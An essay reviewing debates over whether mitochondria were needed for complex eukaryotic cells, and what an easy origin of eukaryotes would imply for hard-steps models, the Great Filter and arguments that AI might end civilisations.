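Lecture notes from Arizona State University (2022), where Lynch works, give rough figures. An *E. coli* cell has a volume of about one cubic micrometre and needs about 30 billion ATP over its lifetime. If a mutation in a protein replaces the amino acid that takes the least ATP to make with the one that takes the most, each copy of the protein needs 59 more ATP. For 10,000 copies, that is 590,000 ATP, or about one part in 50,000 of the cell's lifetime total. Selection can act on a difference this small in a population larger than some tens of thousands, but in a smaller one chance outweighs selection.

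In a cell with 100 times the volume, the same 590,000 ATP would be one part in five million of the energy budget. Large organisms also tend to have smaller populations, which weakens selection further. A gene that selection would remove from bacteria can therefore persist by chance in eukaryotes, and may later become useful. Lynch and Marinov conclude that genomes could expand without mitochondria.

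Lane and Martin objected that Lynch and Marinov had measured how much energy genes need, while energy per gene measures how much the cell can supply. But in 2010 Lane and Martin had defined energy per gene as "the cost of expressing the gene", which is a need. Lynch and Marinov pointed this out in their 2016 letter, *Reply to Lane and Martin*. They also called the ratio of metabolic rate to gene number "meaningless" for ecology and evolution, partly because it ignores how long each organism takes to reproduce. In 2018 they compared using this ratio to rating a car's fuel economy by dividing the size of its tank by its number of parts.

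Chiyomaru and Takemoto (2020), in *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity*, applied Lane and Martin's measure to more species, 36 eukaryotes and 156 prokaryotes. The median eukaryote had 52 times as much power per gene as the median prokaryote, a ratio far below the earlier one of about 1,900. The median eukaryote was also about 800 times as heavy, and once they took cell mass into account, power per gene no longer helped to tell eukaryotes from prokaryotes. Some large prokaryotes, including species of *Thioploca* and *Trichodesmium*, had almost as much power per gene as eukaryotes.

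This is good evidence that eukaryotes have no special energy advantage over prokaryotes of the same mass. It is weaker evidence about whether mitochondria were necessary, because Lane and Martin think that mitochondria allowed cells to become large. If they are right, comparing only cells of equal mass hides the effect. Chiyomaru and Takemoto also had to leave out *Thiomargarita* and *Epulopiscium*, the giant bacteria most important to Lane and Martin's case, for lack of usable data. They could not compare the two datasets directly either, because an author told them that the original was unavailable and that its sources would have to be found again.

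Lynch and Marinov's argument has the same gap. They show that large cells can support more genes because each gene uses a smaller share of the cell's energy, but this does not explain how eukaryotes became large. In *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017), they add that eukaryotes use energy no more efficiently than prokaryotes, and that membrane energetics had no direct, causal role in the transition to eukaryotes. They still call the origin of mitochondria a key event.

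Zachar and Szathmáry take a middle position in their review. They think it very likely that the final expansion of the genome needed energy from mitochondria. But some eukaryotes that have lost their mitochondria have only about 10,000 genes, barely more than large prokaryotes, and Zachar and Szathmáry infer that a cell without mitochondria could have swallowed its food. If Kay and colleagues are right that the host had an elaborate skeleton and internal membranes before the merger, considerable complexity evolved without mitochondria.

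### 120 ATP per glucose

Martin (2025), in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, disputes the figures behind Lynch and Marinov's work, above all their estimate of the ATP needed to make an amino acid, the building block of protein. Lynch and Marinov put it at 23.5 ATP, not counting the further 4 ATP needed to attach the amino acid to a protein. Martin, relying on 1973 work by the microbiologist Adriaan Stouthamer, puts the average at 0.28 ATP for *E. coli* grown on glucose.

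Most of the difference comes from a method that Craig and Weber published in 1998. It adds the ATP a cell uses to make an amino acid to the ATP it could have gained by burning the ingredients instead, which is an opportunity cost. Martin objects that a growing cell has no such choice, because it cannot build proteins from ingredients it has already burned. He compares doing so to building a house with the ashes of firewood.

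Lynch defended his figures in a response published in December 2025. As Martin quotes him, he counts a total of 30 ATP for each amino acid. He then divides the ATP total for an added feature by the cell's lifetime total, which gives the fraction by which the feature slows cell division. Martin (2026) replied in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* by adding up the ATP required for a whole *E. coli* cell. Lynch's method gives 39.7 billion ATP, or about 44 billion with maintenance, compared with Stouthamer's 5.8 billion. Laboratory measurements show that the cell makes only about 10 billion. To reach Lynch's total, it would have to get about 120 ATP from each molecule of glucose, four times the possible yield of about 30.

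The two sides are counting different things. *E. coli* typically turns about half the mass of the glucose it takes up into new cell material. At that yield, a new cell uses nearly two billion glucose molecules, which would give about 50 billion ATP if the cell burned them all. It makes far less ATP because much of the glucose becomes cell material. A figure of 44 billion is therefore possible if it measures all the glucose used, expressed in ATP, but impossible if it measures the ATP made.

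Martin's criticism is strong against comparisons between the larger estimate of a cell's energy needs and the ATP that its membranes can produce. He says that a 2022 model by Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez, which found no energetic effect of mitochondria at the origin of eukaryotes, makes this mistake. His criticism is much weaker against the claim that a gene's share of the energy budget falls as cells get larger. By Martin's own figures, protein accounts for 59% of Stouthamer's total and 57% of Lynch's, so a typical gene's share hardly changes. Martin also accepts that the Craig–Weber method can approximate the energy required by a small burden such as a plasmid, and one additional gene is a small burden. The choice of method matters more for membranes, because lipids account for 0.4% of Stouthamer's total and 22% of Lynch's.

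Even if Martin's estimates of energy use are all correct, it does not follow that complex cells needed mitochondria. He offers a separate calculation to support that claim. Suppose the host was a methanogen, an archaeon that makes methane from hydrogen and carbon dioxide and builds its own amino acids. If genes from the bacterium allowed it to import amino acids instead, it would save about 24 millimoles of ATP per gram of cells. Linking amino acids into the protein in a gram of cells takes about 19 millimoles, so the host could make a second set of proteins that could evolve new functions. A host that also had to convert nitrogen from the air into a usable form would save about 74 millimoles, enough for roughly four sets.

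These savings are large, but they come from a change of diet and don't depend on respiring membranes inside the cell. Martin himself describes another group of methanogens, the ancestors of today's salt-loving archaea, that probably made a similar change with genes from bacteria. They never acquired an organelle or became complex. So the savings don't require a merger and aren't enough to produce a complex cell. The host also may not have been a methanogen. The first Asgard archaeon grown in a laboratory lives on amino acids, and a host like that would already have had the savings.

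Martin also argues from coincidence in his 2026 reply. He says that about 10⁴⁰ prokaryotic cells have ever lived, and that only one became the mitochondrion and only one became its host. He reasons that if mitochondria had nothing to do with the origin of eukaryotes, two independent events, each with odds of one in 10⁴⁰, would have had to coincide, at odds of one in 10⁸⁰. But the number of cells that have lived does not give the probability of either event. The events also need not be independent, since a host that already had a flexible skeleton and internal membranes could have taken in a bacterium more easily. Martin is more cautious in his 2025 paper, where he grants that theories with and without a role for mitochondria "could, in principle, be true".

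### Is there an advantage to explain?

Energy is only the latest proposed explanation for eukaryotic success. An earlier one is the ability to swallow prey, which favoured movement and internal compartments. Another is introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt genes. They let a cell assemble several proteins from one gene and make it easier for parts of different genes to recombine during evolution. Booth and Doolittle's third thesis is that choosing among these explanations remains speculation, and they suspect that no single feature is responsible. If they are right, the merger may not have been the essential step, and several steps may have been essential.

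Their fourth thesis is that the advantage may be an illusion created by eukaryocentric bias. Their main example is the two slime moulds with similar gene counts, *Dictyostelium* and *Myxococcus*. When either runs short of amino acids, its separate cells gather into a fruiting body, in which some cells give up their chance to reproduce so that others can form spores. Without a microscope, it would be hard to tell the bacterial fruiting bodies from the eukaryotic ones. Booth and Doolittle also ask why biologists compare a human with a single bacterium, when a bacterial colony or a mixed community might be a fairer comparison. They see no common scale for comparing the chemical inventions of prokaryotes with the bodies of eukaryotes.

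*Myxococcus* shows that a prokaryote can match a eukaryote of above-average complexity. This is good evidence against the claim that prokaryotes can't form organised bodies at all, but neither organism has tissues or a nervous system.

Booth and Doolittle's statistical argument is about more complex bodies. They quote Lynch, who counts only two origins of complex multicellularity, in animals and vascular plants, and perhaps a third in fungi. He puts the probability that all of these origins occurred in eukaryotes by chance at between 1/4 and 1/2, which is the chance that two or three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way.

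The estimate depends on how many origins one counts. Some biologists also recognise separate origins in red algae, brown algae and more than one group of fungi. With six origins, the chance that all fall among eukaryotes is 1 in 64. A fair coin also overstates the probability of this happening by chance, because prokaryotes had a head start of two billion years or more and have always been far more numerous. If prokaryotes had nine-tenths of the opportunities, the chance of even two origins both falling among eukaryotes would be only 1%.

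Booth and Doolittle concede that it is "unquestionably true" that only eukaryotes have achieved truly complex multicellularity, but they call it speculation to say that things could not have been otherwise. This difference between eukaryotes and prokaryotes suggests that something about eukaryotic cells made complex bodies easier to evolve. It doesn't show that the mitochondrion was responsible, or rule out that a prokaryote could have evolved the same capacity without a merger.

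## What changes for the Great Filter and for arguments about AI if this step was easy?

If the origin of eukaryotes was not a hard step, either because most planets with life would eventually reach it or because complex life could have taken another route, the main estimates of how rare intelligent life is would change less than one might expect. They are based on the timing of life's history and on the absence of any sign of other civilizations, rather than on a list of difficult events.

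### Carter's model

In 1983, Carter started from the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life, when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old. Nothing obvious ties the speed of evolution to the lifetime of a star, so intelligent life probably takes either much less time to evolve than a star's lifetime or much more. If it usually took much less, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth, so Carter concluded that it usually takes much more. In that case, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

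In the hard-steps model, each hard step has a small, constant chance of happening each year. The chance that one such step has happened by time t is roughly proportional to t, so the chance that n of them have happened is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

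On planets where all n steps happen within the habitable window, T, the steps fall like n points scattered at random over the window. They divide it into n + 1 stretches with an average length of T/(n + 1), which is both the expected gap between steps and the expected time left after the last one. This holds whether a step typically takes 50 billion years or 5 trillion, because the planets where it came too late have no observers.

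For Earth, let T be 5.5 billion years, with about 1 billion still to come. The table shows the expected gap for different numbers of hard steps and how well each number predicts the time we have left.

| Hard steps (n) | Expected gap, billion years | Probability of about 1 billion years left, compared with n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.38 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 98% |
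| 5 | 0.92 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.79 | 98% |
| 8 | 0.61 | 88% |

Going from five hard steps to four barely alters the fit. Even a single hard step does only about half as well as five.

Researchers infer n from such durations. Carter first proposed one or two hard steps, when he thought the Earth had about 5 billion habitable years left. Climate research later lowered that figure to about 1 billion, and in 2007 he raised his estimate to between four and eight steps. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, apply the formula to two durations in a window of 5.4 billion years. They calculate 3.9 steps from the 1.1 billion years they think remain, and 12.5 from the 0.4 billion that passed before life appeared. Their middle estimate is at least six.

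The steps are matched to events afterwards. Carter's six steps are the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria (3.5 billion years ago), eukaryotes (at least 1.8 billion), sex (1.2 billion), large animals (0.6 billion) and humans. This list needs revision because LECA, which probably lived about 1.7 billion years ago or earlier, already had the genes for sex.

Removing both eukaryotes and sex from the list of hard steps leaves a gap of 2.9 billion years between photosynthetic bacteria and animals. Four steps scattered at random over 5.5 billion years leave at least one gap that long about a quarter of the time, so the model still fits easily without eukaryotes. Its success is therefore hardly any evidence that the origin of eukaryotes was hard.

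### Waiting for the right environment

Mills and colleagues, who cite Booth and Doolittle's critique, go further and propose that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that each transition had to wait until the environment allowed it and then followed fairly quickly. On this view, the environment changed slowly, and the change was largely caused by living things.

Oxygen is their main example. LECA probably used oxygen for respiration and to make steroids, which suggests that eukaryogenesis needed between 0.001 and 0.4% of the present oxygen level. The atmosphere has held that much since about 2.2 billion years ago. Humans need more than half the present level, and open fires need nearly 88%. Oxygen has reliably been that high only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. On this account, humans appeared late because the Earth was not habitable for them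 earlier.

The dates for eukaryotes fit this reasonably well. In Kay and colleagues' chronology, the partnership that produced mitochondria was under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, and LECA followed within roughly half a billion years. But a shortage of oxygen explains only why eukaryotes did not appear sooner, not how long they usually take to appear once a planet has enough oxygen, and the Earth may have been lucky. Mills and colleagues also acknowledge that when an environmental barrier lifts, several prepared lineages should usually get through. Only one line of eukaryotes is known, so their explanation requires that the others were lost or blocked.

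In 2007, Carter considered the possibility that some outside cause delayed the rise of oxygen. In that case, the useful window shrinks to about 2 billion years, half of it still ahead, and the formula gives only one or two hard steps. He thought it more plausible that life itself raised the oxygen level, as part of a hard step or as its direct result, in which case the longer window still applies. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis produced oxygen, it would probably have built up in the air eventually. They accept that this could take much longer, or never happen, on a planet with a different mass or composition, and they do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

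The length of the delays matters more than which event is removed from the list. With Hanson and colleagues' figures, the estimate based on the time remaining falls from 3.9 hard steps to 3.5 if the delay was half a billion years, and to 2.1 if it was 2 billion years.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Mills and colleagues in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which sorts the steps that life might take into four kinds:

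- An enabling step waits for some condition to change, such as the oxygen level.
- A delay step takes a roughly fixed time.
- A try-try step is a search that can go on indefinitely, with the same chance of success each year. Carter's hard steps are slow searches of this kind.
- A try-once step succeeds or fails once, with no further attempts.

Hanson grants that any of the known transitions could have been an enabling or delay step. His objection is that the intervals between the great transitions are roughly similar to each other, to the time before life appeared and to the time the Earth has left. Several hard steps would produce this pattern. Without them, he thinks, it is a remarkable coincidence that the usual interval matches the time remaining.

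Mills and colleagues themselves report that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are on average 0.84 billion years apart, with gaps ranging from 0.5 to 1.4 billion years. This even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks, because hard steps have equal gaps only on average, and Carter warns that the random scatter is about as large as the gaps. Some researchers have also used even spacing as a test for choosing candidates, which may partly explain why the candidates are evenly spaced.

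Mills and colleagues have more difficulty explaining why so little time remained when humans appeared. They suggest that other planets may have changed much faster than the Earth, which would make our late arrival a matter of chance. This would not be a very large coincidence, because if humans were equally likely to appear at any time in the window, they would have about a one in five chance of appearing in its last fifth.

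Hanson's other objection is that we see no alien civilisations. He estimates that civilisations visible across space arise about once per million galaxies. If no step was hard, one or more very large try-once steps must explain why they are so rare. Mills and colleagues mention a planet's starting conditions as possible try-once steps, but they also predict that signs of technology will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. In an addendum of February 2025, Hanson points out that this prediction puts an extremely large try-once step between our present stage and visible expansion, unless such expansion is impossible. He says that Mills and colleagues don't discuss this.

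This is a serious problem for the claim that no step was improbable, but much less of a problem for the narrower claim that the origin of eukaryotes was easy, because the origin of life could still have been extremely unlikely.

Adding a try-once step lowers the chance that a planet succeeds, but that chance still rises as tⁿ with the same n. So if each planet had only one real opportunity to produce eukaryotes, their origin could have been very improbable without affecting the spacing of events.

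Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues propose a Great Filter that does not depend on eukaryotes in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026). They conjecture that the two hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language, close to the two that Carter suggested in 1983. In each case, a code is useless without machinery to read it, and the code has to help specify that machinery. Using game theory, they argue that evolving populations may be drawn towards such an arrangement but then easily diverted, so that few complete it.

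Booth and Doolittle allow that other transitions may also have been difficult. They add that a step like the origin of the genetic code may have to happen early or not at all, so its early appearance would not show that it was easy. But they do not estimate the probability of either step, so their paper suggests where the improbability might lie without showing how much of it lies there.

### Where the missing improbability goes

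Some made-up numbers show how the Great Filter is affected. Hanson and colleagues assume about 10⁸ stars in an average galaxy, so one visible civilisation per million galaxies is one per 10¹⁴ stars. Suppose the chances for each star multiply as follows:

- eukaryotes arise, given everything they need: 10⁻⁶
- all the other past steps succeed: 10⁻⁷
- a civilisation like ours goes on to become visible: 10⁻¹

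The product is 10⁻¹⁴, as required. If we then learn that eukaryotes arise almost everywhere they can, the product rises to 10⁻⁸, a million times too high. To bring it back to 10⁻¹⁴, we could lower the chance for the other past steps to 10⁻¹³, lower the chance for the future to 10⁻⁷, or split the factor of a million between them.

If the origin of eukaryotes was easy, humanity's prospects look worse, but how much worse depends on how hard the other past steps were. If we hold those steps fixed at 10⁻⁷, our chance of becoming visible falls from one in ten to one in ten million. But nobody knows their probability that well. If we think it equally likely that the whole missing factor belongs to the past or to the future, our chance is the average of those two figures, so it only halves, to about one in twenty.

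*Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026), for example, holds the past fixed by assuming that every habitable Earth-like planet eventually produces eukaryotic cells and a technological species. It then estimates how long such species can last. In its formula, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy depends on the fraction of planets that produce them multiplied by their lifespan, so the absence of visible civilisations limits only the product. If only one planet in a million produced a civilisation, lifespans could be a million times longer for the same number of civilisations.

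The total improbability may not be fixed either. We can infer from an empty sky that visible civilisations are rarer than some limit, but they could be far rarer. If the other steps are improbable enough by themselves to explain the empty sky, they don't have to be any less probable to make up for an easy eukaryogenesis. The factor of a million may also be much too large. If the chance of eukaryogenesis was one in ten, making it certain leaves only a factor of ten for the other steps to account for.

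The result also depends on how we should reason from our own existence. The one-in-twenty calculation leaves out the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) discuss this assumption in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. Other things equal, it favours a filter after our stage, because many more civilisations would then get as far as we have. Someone who accepts it would already expect most of the filter to lie ahead, so learning that the origin of eukaryotes was easy would change their view very little. Shulman and Bostrom add that the possibility of simulated observers complicates this.

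### Grabby aliens

In the model of Hanson and colleagues, a grabby civilisation expands fast, visibly changes the space it holds and keeps others from arising there. The model requires estimates of the speed of expansion, the overall rate at which grabby civilisations appear, and the power n with which the chance of one appearing grows over time. Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate is n = 6, and they consider 3 to 12 plausible.

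The tⁿ rule makes our own date look strangely early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times longer. If their planets stay habitable, the rule implies that they are far more likely than ours to produce advanced life. When n is 6, a planet habitable for a tenth of the longest possible time has only a millionth of the chance of one habitable for the full time. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

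They explain why we evolved so early by supposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe. A species that finds itself in empty space must then have evolved before that happens.

Removing one hard step raises the relative chance of the short-lived planet from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, which is still so low that our early date needs explaining. If only one hard step remained, the relative chance would be 10⁻¹. Mills and colleagues' alternative, with no hard steps, is therefore a much greater challenge to this model than an easy origin of eukaryotes. The possibility that planets around small, long-lived stars are rarely habitable is also a much greater challenge.

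One step is also well within the uncertainty about n. In the model, n depends on more than the number of hard steps on Earth. Hard steps that came before the Earth formed or are still ahead of us would raise it, and long delays would lower it. It also tends to be larger for a whole galaxy than for one planet.

Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date as typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin, and use it to fit how often they appear. They don't multiply the chances of each step, so an easier origin of eukaryotes would not make the model predict more such civilisations.

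An easy origin of eukaryotes could, however, mean more quiet civilisations, which never expand visibly, unlike grabby ones. If quiet civilisations are common and grabby ones are rare, very few quiet civilisations can become grabby. Hanson and colleagues estimate that for even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy, the chance of becoming grabby must be below about one in 10,000. They say such low odds would be a bad sign for humanity's future. But the odds have to be that low only if civilisations are that common, and an easy origin of eukaryotes would not be enough to make them so.

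### Arguments about AI

Some philosophers argue that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably build it too. Shulman and Bostrom object that every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. They list the origin of eukaryotes among the steps whose difficulty this could hide. But engineers don't need to repeat that step, because computers run on electricity and don't need a cell's energy supply. The abilities of AI systems in 2026 are also much more direct evidence of how hard intelligence is to build.

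The origin of eukaryotes matters more to the proposal that AI is the Great Filter. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI typically ends technical civilisations within 100 to 200 years, before they can settle other planets. This would leave one or two such civilisations in the Milky Way at any time. But he assumes that one in ten suitable planets produces a technical civilisation. If only one in a million produced eukaryotes, the Galaxy would be silent even if AI destroyed no civilisations. If eukaryotes originate easily, a future filter must account for more of the silence, but this is not evidence that the filter is AI.

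A common objection to AI as the Great Filter applies however easily eukaryotes arose. An AI that destroyed its makers could expand across space, and we should see it as easily as any other civilisation. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a forum post, answers that most such AIs might be unstable and fail. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines might expand without being conspicuous. Both are possible, but they would explain an empty sky only if almost every such AI failed or stayed hidden.
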